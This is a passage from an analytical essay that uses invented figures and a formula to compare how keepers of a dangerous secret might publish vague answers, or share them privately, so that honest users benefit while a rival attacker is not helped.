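3. For every permitted p, the message is therefore worth at most 40p. At 12.5% this is exactly 5, and at lower probabilities she gets less than 40p.
4. Since p averages 5%, the messages are worth at most 40 × 0.05 = 2 on average.

A plain answer is worth 9 to her, so she keeps at most two ninths of its value. The oracle can reach this limit by adapting the earlier refusal scheme so that it says "perhaps" in place of every yes and about 37% of the noes. She would hear "perhaps" 40% of the time and gain 5 each time. The scheme is also safer than the pool, because a failed attempt at process X makes the rival more pessimistic about X and gives him no information about anything else.

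The table compares the public options, again with invented figures.

| What the keepers publish | Value to an honest user | Does the rival try? |
|---|---|---|
| A plain yes or no | 9 | Yes, after a yes |
| Nothing | 0 | No |
| Whether at least one of ten is feasible | 1.97 | Yes, if he is willing to search the pool |
| How many of ten are feasible | 1.97 | Yes, at once if the number is two or more |
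| A yes or no, 27% of them false | 1.46 | Not after a single answer |
| "No" or "perhaps" | 2 | No |

The limit is so low because the honest user and the rival read the same message. Both start at 5% and end up with the same probability, so the keepers can help her without helping him only if that probability falls between her threshold of 10% and his of 12.5%. A series of hints can't get around this, because the limit applies to everything the keepers publish about process X taken together.

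With different thresholds the result would be different. If h is the honest user's threshold and r is the rival's, and both are above the prior, the share of the plain answer's value that she can keep is

(1 − h/r) / (1 − h),

or nothing if r is no higher than h. The prior does not appear in the formula. With h at 10%, the rival's costs make a great deal of difference:

| Cost of an attempt | Rival's threshold | Most the honest user can keep, out of 9 |
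|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 0 |
| 100 | 12.5% | 2 |
| 200 | 25% | 6 |
| 400 | 50% | 8 |

Vague public answers could therefore work quite well for capabilities that take a lot of resources to attempt but few to guard against. They are nearly useless when an attempt takes few resources, as with most attacks on software. The keepers would also need to know both thresholds and the prior to choose the right message.

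The formula assumes that the two readers start from the same probability. If an honest user already knew more about process X and put its chance of being feasible at 9%, the same "perhaps" would raise her estimate to 21% and the rival's to only 12.5%, so she would keep nearly three fifths of the value of a plain answer. If the rival were better informed than the user, the rival would have the advantage.

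### Telling only the defenders

The limit disappears if the keepers can give honest users and the rival different messages. Honest users who hear the plain answer in private keep all 9 units each, and a rival who hears nothing stays at 5%. Staged access tries to achieve this, but it brings back the problem of keeping the answer secret.

The same figures give a rough estimate of the value of secrecy. As before, N is the number of honest users and D is the harm that the rival's success would do to everyone else. A private answer gives each honest user 7 units more than the best safe public message. If the rival learns of it in time, it also gives him a 4% chance of success, as a public yes-or-no answer would. When ten organisations knew the secret, the chance of a leak within 16 months was about 56%, so the private answer is better as long as 0.04 × 0.56 × D is less than 7 × N, or D is less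 than about 312 × N. With fifty organisations, the chance of a leak was 98%, and this limit falls to about 178 × N. Publishing the plain answer to everybody beats the safe message when D is less than 175 × N, so sharing the answer privately among fifty organisations is hardly better than publishing it.
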